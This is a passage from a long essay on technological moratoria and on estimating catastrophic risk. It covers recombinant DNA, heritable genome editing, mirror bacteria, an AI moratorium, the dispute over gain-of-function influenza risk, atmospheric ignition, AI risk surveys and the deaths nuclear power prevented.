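
which is hardly any change. After another ten years without a disaster, this time under loose precautions, it should fall to about 5%. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the real case. The quiet years after the NIH loosened its rules are better evidence of safety than the quiet years before.

Scientists learned more from direct tests. Berg and colleagues had listed the main unknowns, including how well laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world. When volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it usually disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserted DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a strain that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put the genome of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus,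 into K-12. Mice that swallowed or were injected with the live bacteria did not become infected.

The NIH team did the polyoma experiment under the strictest containment, although the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer experiments of that type. The experiment lowered the estimate of risk, which further waiting could not have done. But most of this evidence concerns K-12, so it is a weaker guide to work with other bacteria.

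Whether the moratorium was worth it depends on what research it delayed and what would have happened without it. In the formula's terms, *r* was close to 1, *d* was about seven months and *B* covered only a few kinds of experiment. Even a small reduction in the chance of disaster could have justified such a short and narrow pause. But most of the reduction came from the precautions, and Berg's committee could have asked for those without asking anyone to stop. Nobody knows whether biologists would then have adopted them as quickly.

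### Heritable genome editing

New editing tools revived the question about human genes that the Asilomar statement left aside. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that will be used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. Doctors already treat patients by editing genes in other cells, but the patients' children do not inherit those changes.

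In 2017 two American academies concluded that heritable editing might become permissible after more research, but only to prevent serious diseases and under tight restrictions (KEDT, *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK*, 2017). Marcy Darnovsky, who runs a group that monitors genetic technologies, doubted that limiting it to prevention would keep people from using it for enhancement.

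The following year, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he said he had edited to resist HIV. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that scientists condemned the work, that He received a three-year jail sentence in 2019, and that 70 countries now have laws against the practice. The punishment may have deterred others, but it came after the births. Other scientists did not openly copy him, so the norm survived this breach.

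Three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they argued that it was unsafe, that there was no compelling medical need for it, and that the world lacked the regulation and ethical agreement to proceed. They wanted stronger national bans, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

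These terms differ from those of 1974 in who has to give up work they want to do. Berg's committee asked biologists to defer experiments that its own members and their close colleagues wanted to do. The 2025 organisations mostly represent people who develop treatments for existing patients, and they worried that a scandal over edited babies would damage their own field. That does not make them wrong, but their willingness to stop is little evidence of whether the people who want to edit embryos will agree.

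Some of those people are raising private money, so no common public funder could stop them. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that hoped to develop embryo editing and possibly use it in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because its founders fell out, and one of them has started another company, Origin Genomics. When reports of such efforts appeared in 2025, the three organisations repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) and rejected the claim that the technology was ready.

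The safety argument may weaken over the ten years. The older editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes or the loss of a chromosome. A newer method, base editing, can change a single letter. Hunt reports that two recent studies used it on early human embryos with unprecedented precision, though scientists warn that significant obstacles remain before anyone could safely edit viable embryos. Amander Clark, a biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in either study, said that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing was "a non-starter".

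The 2025 announcement gives a length of time but no test for whether editing has become safe enough. It also leaves open whether safety alone would be sufficient. People who object only to the medical risk and people who object to parents choosing their children's traits can support the same moratorium while the method is dangerous. They will disagree about when to lift it, because making editing safe would resolve only the first objection.

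That disagreement had already begun by late 2026. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional case for prohibition. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a national meeting in October on whether South Africa should ever allow heritable editing. The country's research ethics council had withdrawn a section on the practice from the 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns.

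### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, scientists proposed restraint on mirror bacteria, which they thought nobody could make for at least another decade. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems and enzymes work by recognising shapes, so they might fail against it. The bacterium could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but the scientists argued that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive if it escaped. Several of them had previously considered making mirror organisms a long-term goal.

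The scientists opposed creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not oppose work on mirror molecules in general, some of which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Most of the expected benefit is therefore still available, so *B* is small. Nobody has an established business in mirror bacteria to lose either.

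The scope is hardest to set for work that falls between making such drugs and making a living mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make the drugs easier to produce but would be a large step towards the cell. A moratorium on only the finished organism would still let researchers complete most of the preparation, but extending it to every useful component would sacrifice more benefits and lead more scientists to oppose it.

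The world can also tolerate fewer breaches with mirror bacteria than with edited embryos. RAND's *Mirror Life* warns that once a viable organism exists, knowledge of how to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly and make containment impossible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's strategy, says some people might go ahead anyway, because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk or want a weapon. The strategy recommends that the United States work with China and share information openly, because materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work.

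So restraint on mirror life gives up little, but it has to hold everywhere, which is demanding even if most researchers are already persuaded. At the end of July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. In October, The Straits Times was still publishing calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

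It is hard to set a condition for ending a moratorium on mirror bacteria, because building a mirror bacterium to test its safety would create the danger that the moratorium is meant to prevent. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but the results may not show how a whole organism would behave. Unless someone specifies what evidence would be enough to end the moratorium, it may in practice be relinquishment.

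### Moratorium or pause

In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues for a moratorium rather than a pause. He thinks "pause" implies that people want to reach the destination and are only choosing when, and he doubts that they should want to reach superintelligence in the foreseeable future. He would set a line that developers may not cross and let people in the future move it if they have good reason. He compares this to someone who decides not to go skydiving but can still change their mind if their child later brings good evidence that it is safe.

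Ord thinks it would be illegitimate to create superintelligence while well under half of the people on Earth think it is a good idea and many have never considered it. The end of a six-month pause would not make it legitimate.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, replied that companies immediately ask what they would have to do for the moratorium to end. Ord would suggest some conditions, such as the normal standards of evidence for imposing large risks on strangers, but he would not promise that meeting a fixed list would be enough. But developers have less reason to fund the safety work if they cannot know what would be enough. A fixed list avoids this problem but may omit a danger that nobody has noticed yet. In 1974, Berg's committee compromised by stating broad conditions and calling a meeting to judge them.

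Wiblin also worried that a moratorium imposed too early would look like a false alarm, and that the backlash would make it harder to impose one when the danger was real. Chip production could continue during the moratorium, so progress might be unusually fast once it ended. By then, more companies might also have reached the permitted limit and be ready to race. Ord agreed that these things could happen, and suggested that governments could also restrict chipmaking equipment, since very few companies make it.

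He also thinks a moratorium may become easier to keep over time, as people get used to it and investors write off their losses. His example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which he thinks became firmer when the Korean War ended without anyone using them. The norm against heritable editing is a less encouraging example, because it has lasted for decades but is now under more pressure from better tools and private money. A norm may grow stronger while the technology stays equally tempting, but it may weaken if the technology becomes cheaper or safer.

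Others object to a moratorium that never ends. One writer in *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks a moratorium lasting years or decades could be very valuable, "but only if we eventually lift it". If other science continued, the forbidden AI would keep getting easier to build, and governments would need ever stricter measures to prevent it. Ord's version allows later generations to lift the ban but does not guarantee that they will, and officials who have spent decades enforcing a rule may be slow to admit that it is no longer necessary.

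### Whether people can stop wanting a technology

Most of the terms so far are ways to stop people from doing something they still want to do. Ord thinks advocates of restraint should also try to change what people want. In remarks that Wiblin (2026) published with the interview, he points out that between about 1880 and 1920, intellectuals of every kind discussed eugenics and expected people to redesign future generations once they could. Ord says people now have the means, but no one is cloning humans or engineering genetically superior ones. The reason he gives is that "we stopped wanting to do it," which he attributes to morality rather than to inspectors watching every laboratory.

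If Ord is right, a norm can succeed where even the best-drafted treaty fails, because it works inside laboratories that no inspector visits and leaves fewer people to catch. He compares it to votes for women in England, which men granted even though an analyst who considered only incentives would have predicted that they would keep their power.

But "no one" is too strong. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss new reproductive technologies, and Undark reports clear interest in editing embryos to make people smarter and stronger as well as healthier. He Jiankui had edited embryos seven years earlier, when the norm was already widespread. A norm that 99% of researchers accept may be enough for edited embryos, but not for mirror bacteria.

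Morality is also only one possible explanation for the absence of human clones. Many countries prohibit human cloning, few people have much to gain from it, and attempts to clone other mammals often fail or produce unhealthy animals. To separate the effect of morality from these other causes, we would need a case in which people refused to use a procedure that was safe, legal and profitable.

Even where a norm did matter, it may have formed too slowly, or only after too much harm, to be a model for future restraint. Opinion turned against eugenics partly because of forced sterilisations and the crimes of Nazi Germany. Advocates of restraint want norms to form before such harm occurs. The scientists who gave up the goal of making mirror life are a better example for them, since they changed their minds after studying the danger, before anyone had been hurt.

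### Questions for anyone drafting the terms

A proposal for restraint can answer each question below before it takes effect. An observer could notice the signs of failure while there may still be time to change the terms.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Which activity must stop, and how would someone recognise it? | Informed people disagree about whether a particular project breaks the rule, or developers switch to another method with the same danger |
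| What may continue? | Permitted work is completing most of the steps towards the forbidden result |
| Who has to stop? | The people who agreed were not planning to do the work, and those who were planning to do it have not agreed |
| What gives them a reason to comply? | Someone can break the rule and still obtain money, materials and recognition |
| How would others find out about a breach, and how many could they tolerate? | Discovery depends on the offender announcing it, or punishment can come only after irreversible harm |
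| What must people learn or build in the meantime? | Nobody has the money or responsibility to do the necessary research |
| What would end the restraint? | A deadline approaches with no agreed test, or supporters add a new condition whenever developers meet an old one |
| Who decides whether the conditions have been met? | Everyone with a vote wants to resume, or everyone with a vote would lose power by allowing it |

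## Estimating the harm of a technology with no track record

An insurer can estimate how likely a house is to burn down by counting fires in similar houses. Nobody can estimate the probability that a technology will cause a catastrophe this way if no such catastrophe has ever happened. If an event has not occurred in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Fifty years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 6% a year. And if the disaster would kill everyone, anyone alive to check the record will find no past cases, however high the risk.

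When there are no past accidents to count, one can break the path to disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each, or count near misses, in which some of the steps happened but not all. Sometimes the same process has already occurred many times in nature without harm. If none of these kinds of evidence is available, one can ask experts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that people who have to choose anyway must work with rough and contested judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice.

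### Two estimates of the risk from influenza research

In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported making versions of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Work that makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease is one kind of *gain-of-function research*. Supporters hoped to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, while critics feared that a modified virus would escape and cause one.

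*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the risk of such research in steps. American records showed four infections among workers in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In simple models, the chance that one such infection would spread out of control was 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the paper assumes that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. The resulting expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

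Their paper puts the lowest death toll of such a pandemic at 2 million, but its inputs multiply to about 17 million (24% of 7 billion people, times 1%). The expected toll of 2,000 is consistent only with the larger number, so the 2 million is probably a slip. The error doesn't affect the result, but it shows how easily mistakes get into such calculations.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that these figures ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He started from the same accident reports, lowered the probability because none of the infections involved a virus, and lowered it further for each precaution. He concluded that in a laboratory with ten workers, an infection that spread to others would happen far less often than once every 33 billion years. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*,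 Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every reduction. The table compares the estimates for a laboratory of ten people over one year.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014 | Fouchier, 2015 | Gap | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% | Below 0.014% | 14 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteria laboratories |
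| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | No change | Divides by 10 | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | No change | Divides by about 3 | 3 | The accident rate already reflects vaccination against many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No change | Divides by 5 | 5 | The rate already reflects prompt treatment, and the drugs may not work on a new strain |
| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% | Starts from 5% to 60% | 1 | None |
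| A treated worker sheds less virus | No change | Divides by 100 | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, if anyone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | No change | Divides by 100 | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and quarantine also requires someone to notice |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | No change | Divides by 2 | 2 | Scientists used ferrets because they expected them to predict spread in people |
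| Result | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million | |

Most of the gap comes from adjustments that nobody had measured. The two factors of 100 together account for a factor of 10,000 in the 40-million-fold difference. Fouchier justified the one for quarantine by reasoning that an isolated worker would meet one other person or nobody, instead of about 100 people in five days. That is sensible if someone knows the worker is infected. But multiplying the factors together assumes they fail independently, and a single unnoticed infection would make several of them fail at once. If one infection in ten went unnoticed until it had spread, and neither factor of 100 applied to it, the two together would reduce the risk about tenfold instead of 10,000-fold, and Fouchier's result would be about a thousand times higher.

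Near misses suggest that this worry is realistic. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they wrongly believed it was safe. Precautions in the secure laboratory do not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. These incidents would not appear in a count of infections unless someone fell ill.

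The absence of viral infections in the American records is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fouchier treated zero cases in 2,044 laboratory-years as a rate below 1 in 2,044. The correct upper limit is 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is not much lower than the 0.2% he was trying to replace. Even that limit is too low, because the 2,044 years include laboratories that did not work on viruses.

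The first estimate may be too high. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that laboratories doing this work may be safer than average, that a virus that spreads in ferrets may not spread in people, and that it might kill fewer than 1% of those infected. Neither side was neutral, since Lipsitch and Inglesby had already called for a moratorium, and Fouchier did the research and held a related patent. The figure for a laboratory as careful as Fouchier's is probably lower than 0.01%, but the evidence doesn't come close to supporting one 40 million times lower.

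If, as Fouchier argues, the modified viruses are mostly harmless to people, the research is less risky but also less valuable, because the experiments are a poor guide to which natural viruses are dangerous. In a hypothetical example from Lipsitch and Inglesby, only a quarter of the strains are dangerous to people. The risk is then a quarter of what it would be if all of them were, but officials who use the results to identify dangerous viruses are wrong three times out of four.

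### What the funding pause settled

In January 2012, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 39 researchers agreed to pause their work for 60 days. They extended the pause and declared it over after a year. In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Officials also called this a pause, but it was a moratorium because it was to last until they had a new policy.

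The government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits, and the resulting 2016 report ran to about a thousand pages. Gryphon mostly compared modified strains with natural ones, because the data on human error and laboratory accidents were too poor to give reliable absolute probabilities. The government's biosecurity advisers then concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function experiments needed extra oversight. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework for that subset, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. The study helped identify which experiments were worrying, but it didn't establish how often one would cause a pandemic, which was what Fouchier and his critics disagreed about.

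American policy is now much stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) states that some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance" because its benefits do not outweigh its risks. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Borderline projects can still get funding after several reviews, including one by an independent body. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and points to a footnote that extends it to creating mirror organisms.

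CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that agencies were due to implement the policy in mid-November, and that the American Society for Microbiology thinks its categories are too broad and will weaken the response to outbreaks. The policy does not yet stop privately funded work. The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes the policy's statement that stopping all such research would take a new statute. The government has decided not to pay for the most worrying experiments, even though scientists never agreed on the probability of an escape.

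### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists can sometimes set a limit on a risk without guessing how often people make mistakes. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the idea and thought it extremely unlikely. Oppenheimer travelled to consult Arthur Compton, who was directing the research.

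Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Some later accounts have mistaken this threshold for the physicists' estimate of the risk. In 1976 Bethe denied that there had been any such probability and said ignition was impossible.

The best-known written analysis is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy nitrogen fusion could release with the energy the hot gas would radiate away. Nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates properly, so they assumed rates as high as they thought possible, and found that the gas would still lose more energy than it gained. This is a better way to handle ignorance than Fouchier's, because if the assumed rates were wrong,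 the real danger was probably smaller than calculated. But they also wrote that the argument was complex, that it lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that further work was highly desirable.

Eight years later, scientists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, got a related calculation badly wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a contribution from lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

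### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues conclude that a safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The overall risk is the report's own estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

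Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of disaster if it is. The overall risk is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the answer would hardly change. Ord and colleagues use a milder example with a 0.1% risk if the argument is flawed, which gives about one in a million.

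It is reasonable to assume at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

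That analysis relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. Observers can exist only where their own planet has survived, so we would find ourselves on a surviving planet even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Their estimate supported the original conclusion, but by then the accelerator had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed argument.

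The usual remedy is a second, independent argument. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have made some that destroyed certain dense stars. The black holes would be a danger only if both arguments were wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, but no human reasoning is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

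One objection to the correction is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Another objection is that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, the one-in-a-million risk in their example falls only to about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original report's figure.

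The weak point is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, because it is usually a guess. Guessing one in a million instead of 1% makes the result reassuring again. The influenza dispute is easier because there is a rival estimate to use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Fouchier's reasoning is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the lower of his critics' figures. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000 per laboratory-year, which is a tenth of his critics' lower figure but over 300,000 times his own highest one. Even a reader who mostly believes Fouchier should therefore accept an estimate much closer to his critics' than to his.

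### Survey and panel estimates for AI

Advanced AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays that helped physicists assess the risk from particle colliders. Near misses, such as the AI incidents of 2026, can show how safeguards fail, but not how often a failure would end in catastrophe. Researchers also dispute most steps in the causal chain. Estimates therefore rest on expert judgement, and experts often mean different things by "catastrophe". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) found that both sides of the debate use words like "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely. The paper also separates accidents and misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to make a weapon, from AI that pursues its own goals against human interests. A forecaster might give very different probabilities for the two.

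AI Impacts runs the largest surveys, which question researchers who publish at major machine-learning conferences. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 2023 round had about four times as many participants and the same median. Katja Grace, who leads the project, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, when the results of a 2024 round had not yet been published.

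The Forecasting Research Institute had people debate each other. In its 2022 tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023), AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) spent months exchanging reasons for their forecasts. For a later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute chose 22 people who disagreed sharply and had them look for the source of their disagreement.

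| Study | Outcome | Median estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% |
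| *Roots of Disagreement*, 2024 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |

The estimates in the first two rows can't both be right. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different researchers answered the two questions, and many may have been choosing between the round numbers 5% and 10%. But mentioning a specific cause can also make an outcome easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

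Other changes of wording have larger effects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, and the median answer was a few per cent. When it asked for odds instead and gave examples of very rare events, the median fell below one in a million. Wording also seems to affect answers about timing. Researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't give a 50% chance of its being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. Most people would expect those dates to be close together.

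In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Bouchard (2025) makes a similar criticism of a more recent panel question, which made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Respondents who expected none of the three still had to pick one, and their answers then look like support for it.

The two groups in the last row of the table differ by a factor of more than 150, and better wording would not remove that disagreement. They discussed the question at length, but neither moved far towards the other. Part of the difference was about time, since their views on the next thousand years were much closer. Expert estimates also vary widely around the median of 5%. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

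Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed always raises an estimate of one in a billion, but it can move a middling estimate, like those for AI, either way. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 0.01%, with a one-in-ten chance that the reasoning is flawed and a 5% risk if it is. The estimate rises to about 0.5%. If someone else argues for 90%, with an even chance that the reasoning is flawed and the same 5% risk if it is, the estimate falls to about 48%. Confident optimists and confident pessimists should therefore both move towards the middle. Even so, the corrected estimates are far above the tiny probabilities that make people suspicious of arguments about enormous stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also notes this about AI.

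### What the forecasters' record shows

Nobody can yet check a forecast about extinction by 2100, but some of the same people's other forecasts can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Surveyed researchers also underestimated the pace of progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

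The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton erred the other way in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while some enthusiasts have expected it to replace workers too soon.

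We can split the risk estimate into the chance that very powerful AI arrives by some date and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% for arrival by 2050 and 5% for catastrophe if it arrives, which makes 1% overall. If the record persuades them to raise the first number to 60%, the risk by 2050 rises to 3%. The Olympiad result gives them much less reason to change the second number, because a wrong forecast about mathematics tests is weak evidence about whether people can control a powerful system. The superforecasters' poor record therefore suggests that their estimates of the risk over the next few decades are too low, but it doesn't show by how much, or that the most worried experts are right.

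All the risk estimates in the table also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are better evidence of how much informed people disagreed than of what those people would say now. Choosing which of the disputed estimates to act on requires a separate decision rule.

Whether to pause depends on how fast the risk falls, not on its level, so agreeing on a value of p0 would not settle the question. Two forecasters might put the risk at 40% and 4% but both expect a year's delay to reduce it by one percentage point. If they agree about everything else, they have equal reason to want the delay.

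## Estimating the benefits that restraint would cost

How far a year's delay must reduce the risk depends on B, the benefits forgone in that year. To estimate B, one has to compare two futures, one in which people go ahead with the technology and one in which they refrain:

benefits forgone = benefits if people go ahead − benefits if they refrain

Existing alternatives usually provide some of the benefits that a new technology would. If a new drug would save 1,000 patients a year and an older one would save 900 of the same patients, not developing the new drug would result in 100 more deaths a year, not 1,000.

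Estimates of the benefits lost to restraint can also be too low. People usually improve a technology as they use it, so starting late may delay the improvements too. In this invented example, a technology's yearly benefit grows from 10 to 40 and then stays there.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| Start a year later | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
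| Lost | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The delay reduces total benefits by 40, although the technology would have produced only 10 in its first year. But if researchers keep improving the design during the delay, so that the technology starts at 20 instead of 10, the loss falls to 10.

Some losses are easy to miss because nobody can identify the victims. After a reactor explodes, investigators can name the workers who died. If people burn coal because nobody built a reactor, the smoke will kill some of them, but doctors can't tell which deaths it caused.

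### Deaths from burning other fuels

Nuclear power is a good case to practise on, because researchers know how much electricity reactors have generated and roughly how many people other fuels kill. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009.

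They assumed that coal would otherwise have supplied the electricity from every reactor that ran at more than 65% of its capacity on average, and that gas would have supplied the rest. This made the substitute about 95% coal. For each terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours), they counted 28.67 deaths from coal, 2.82 from gas and 0.074 from nuclear power. These figures come from European data and include deaths from accidents and air pollution at every stage from mining the fuel to disposing of the waste.

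By the same method, nuclear power itself caused 4,900 deaths. Dividing that by 0.074 deaths per TWh gives about 66,000 TWh of electricity, which we can use to roughly estimate how many deaths there would have been if other sources had replaced nuclear power.

| Assumed substitute | Deaths per TWh, minus nuclear power's own | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 95% coal, 5% gas | 27.3 | 1.8 million |
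| Half coal, half gas | 15.7 | 1.0 million |
| All gas | 2.7 | 0.2 million |

The estimate changes about tenfold depending on which fuel is assumed to replace nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen chose coal because coal plants resembled nuclear plants in size, running hours and cost. Most reactors also date from before 1990, and efficient gas plants that could run around the clock arrived only in the early 1990s. This is a good argument for assuming coal in estimates of the past, but it is weaker for projections. For 2010 to 2050, they calculated that nuclear power could prevent between 420,000 and 7 million deaths, depending on the fuel it replaces and how many reactors countries build. They called these figures upper limits because renewable energy could replace some of the reactors.

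The number of deaths per TWh is also uncertain, by a factor of about four in either direction, so even with 95% coal, the true total could be from about 450,000 to 7 million. Benjamin Sovacool and other energy researchers criticised the study. The two scientists replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013), denying that they had singled out the worst estimates for coal or presumed that nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

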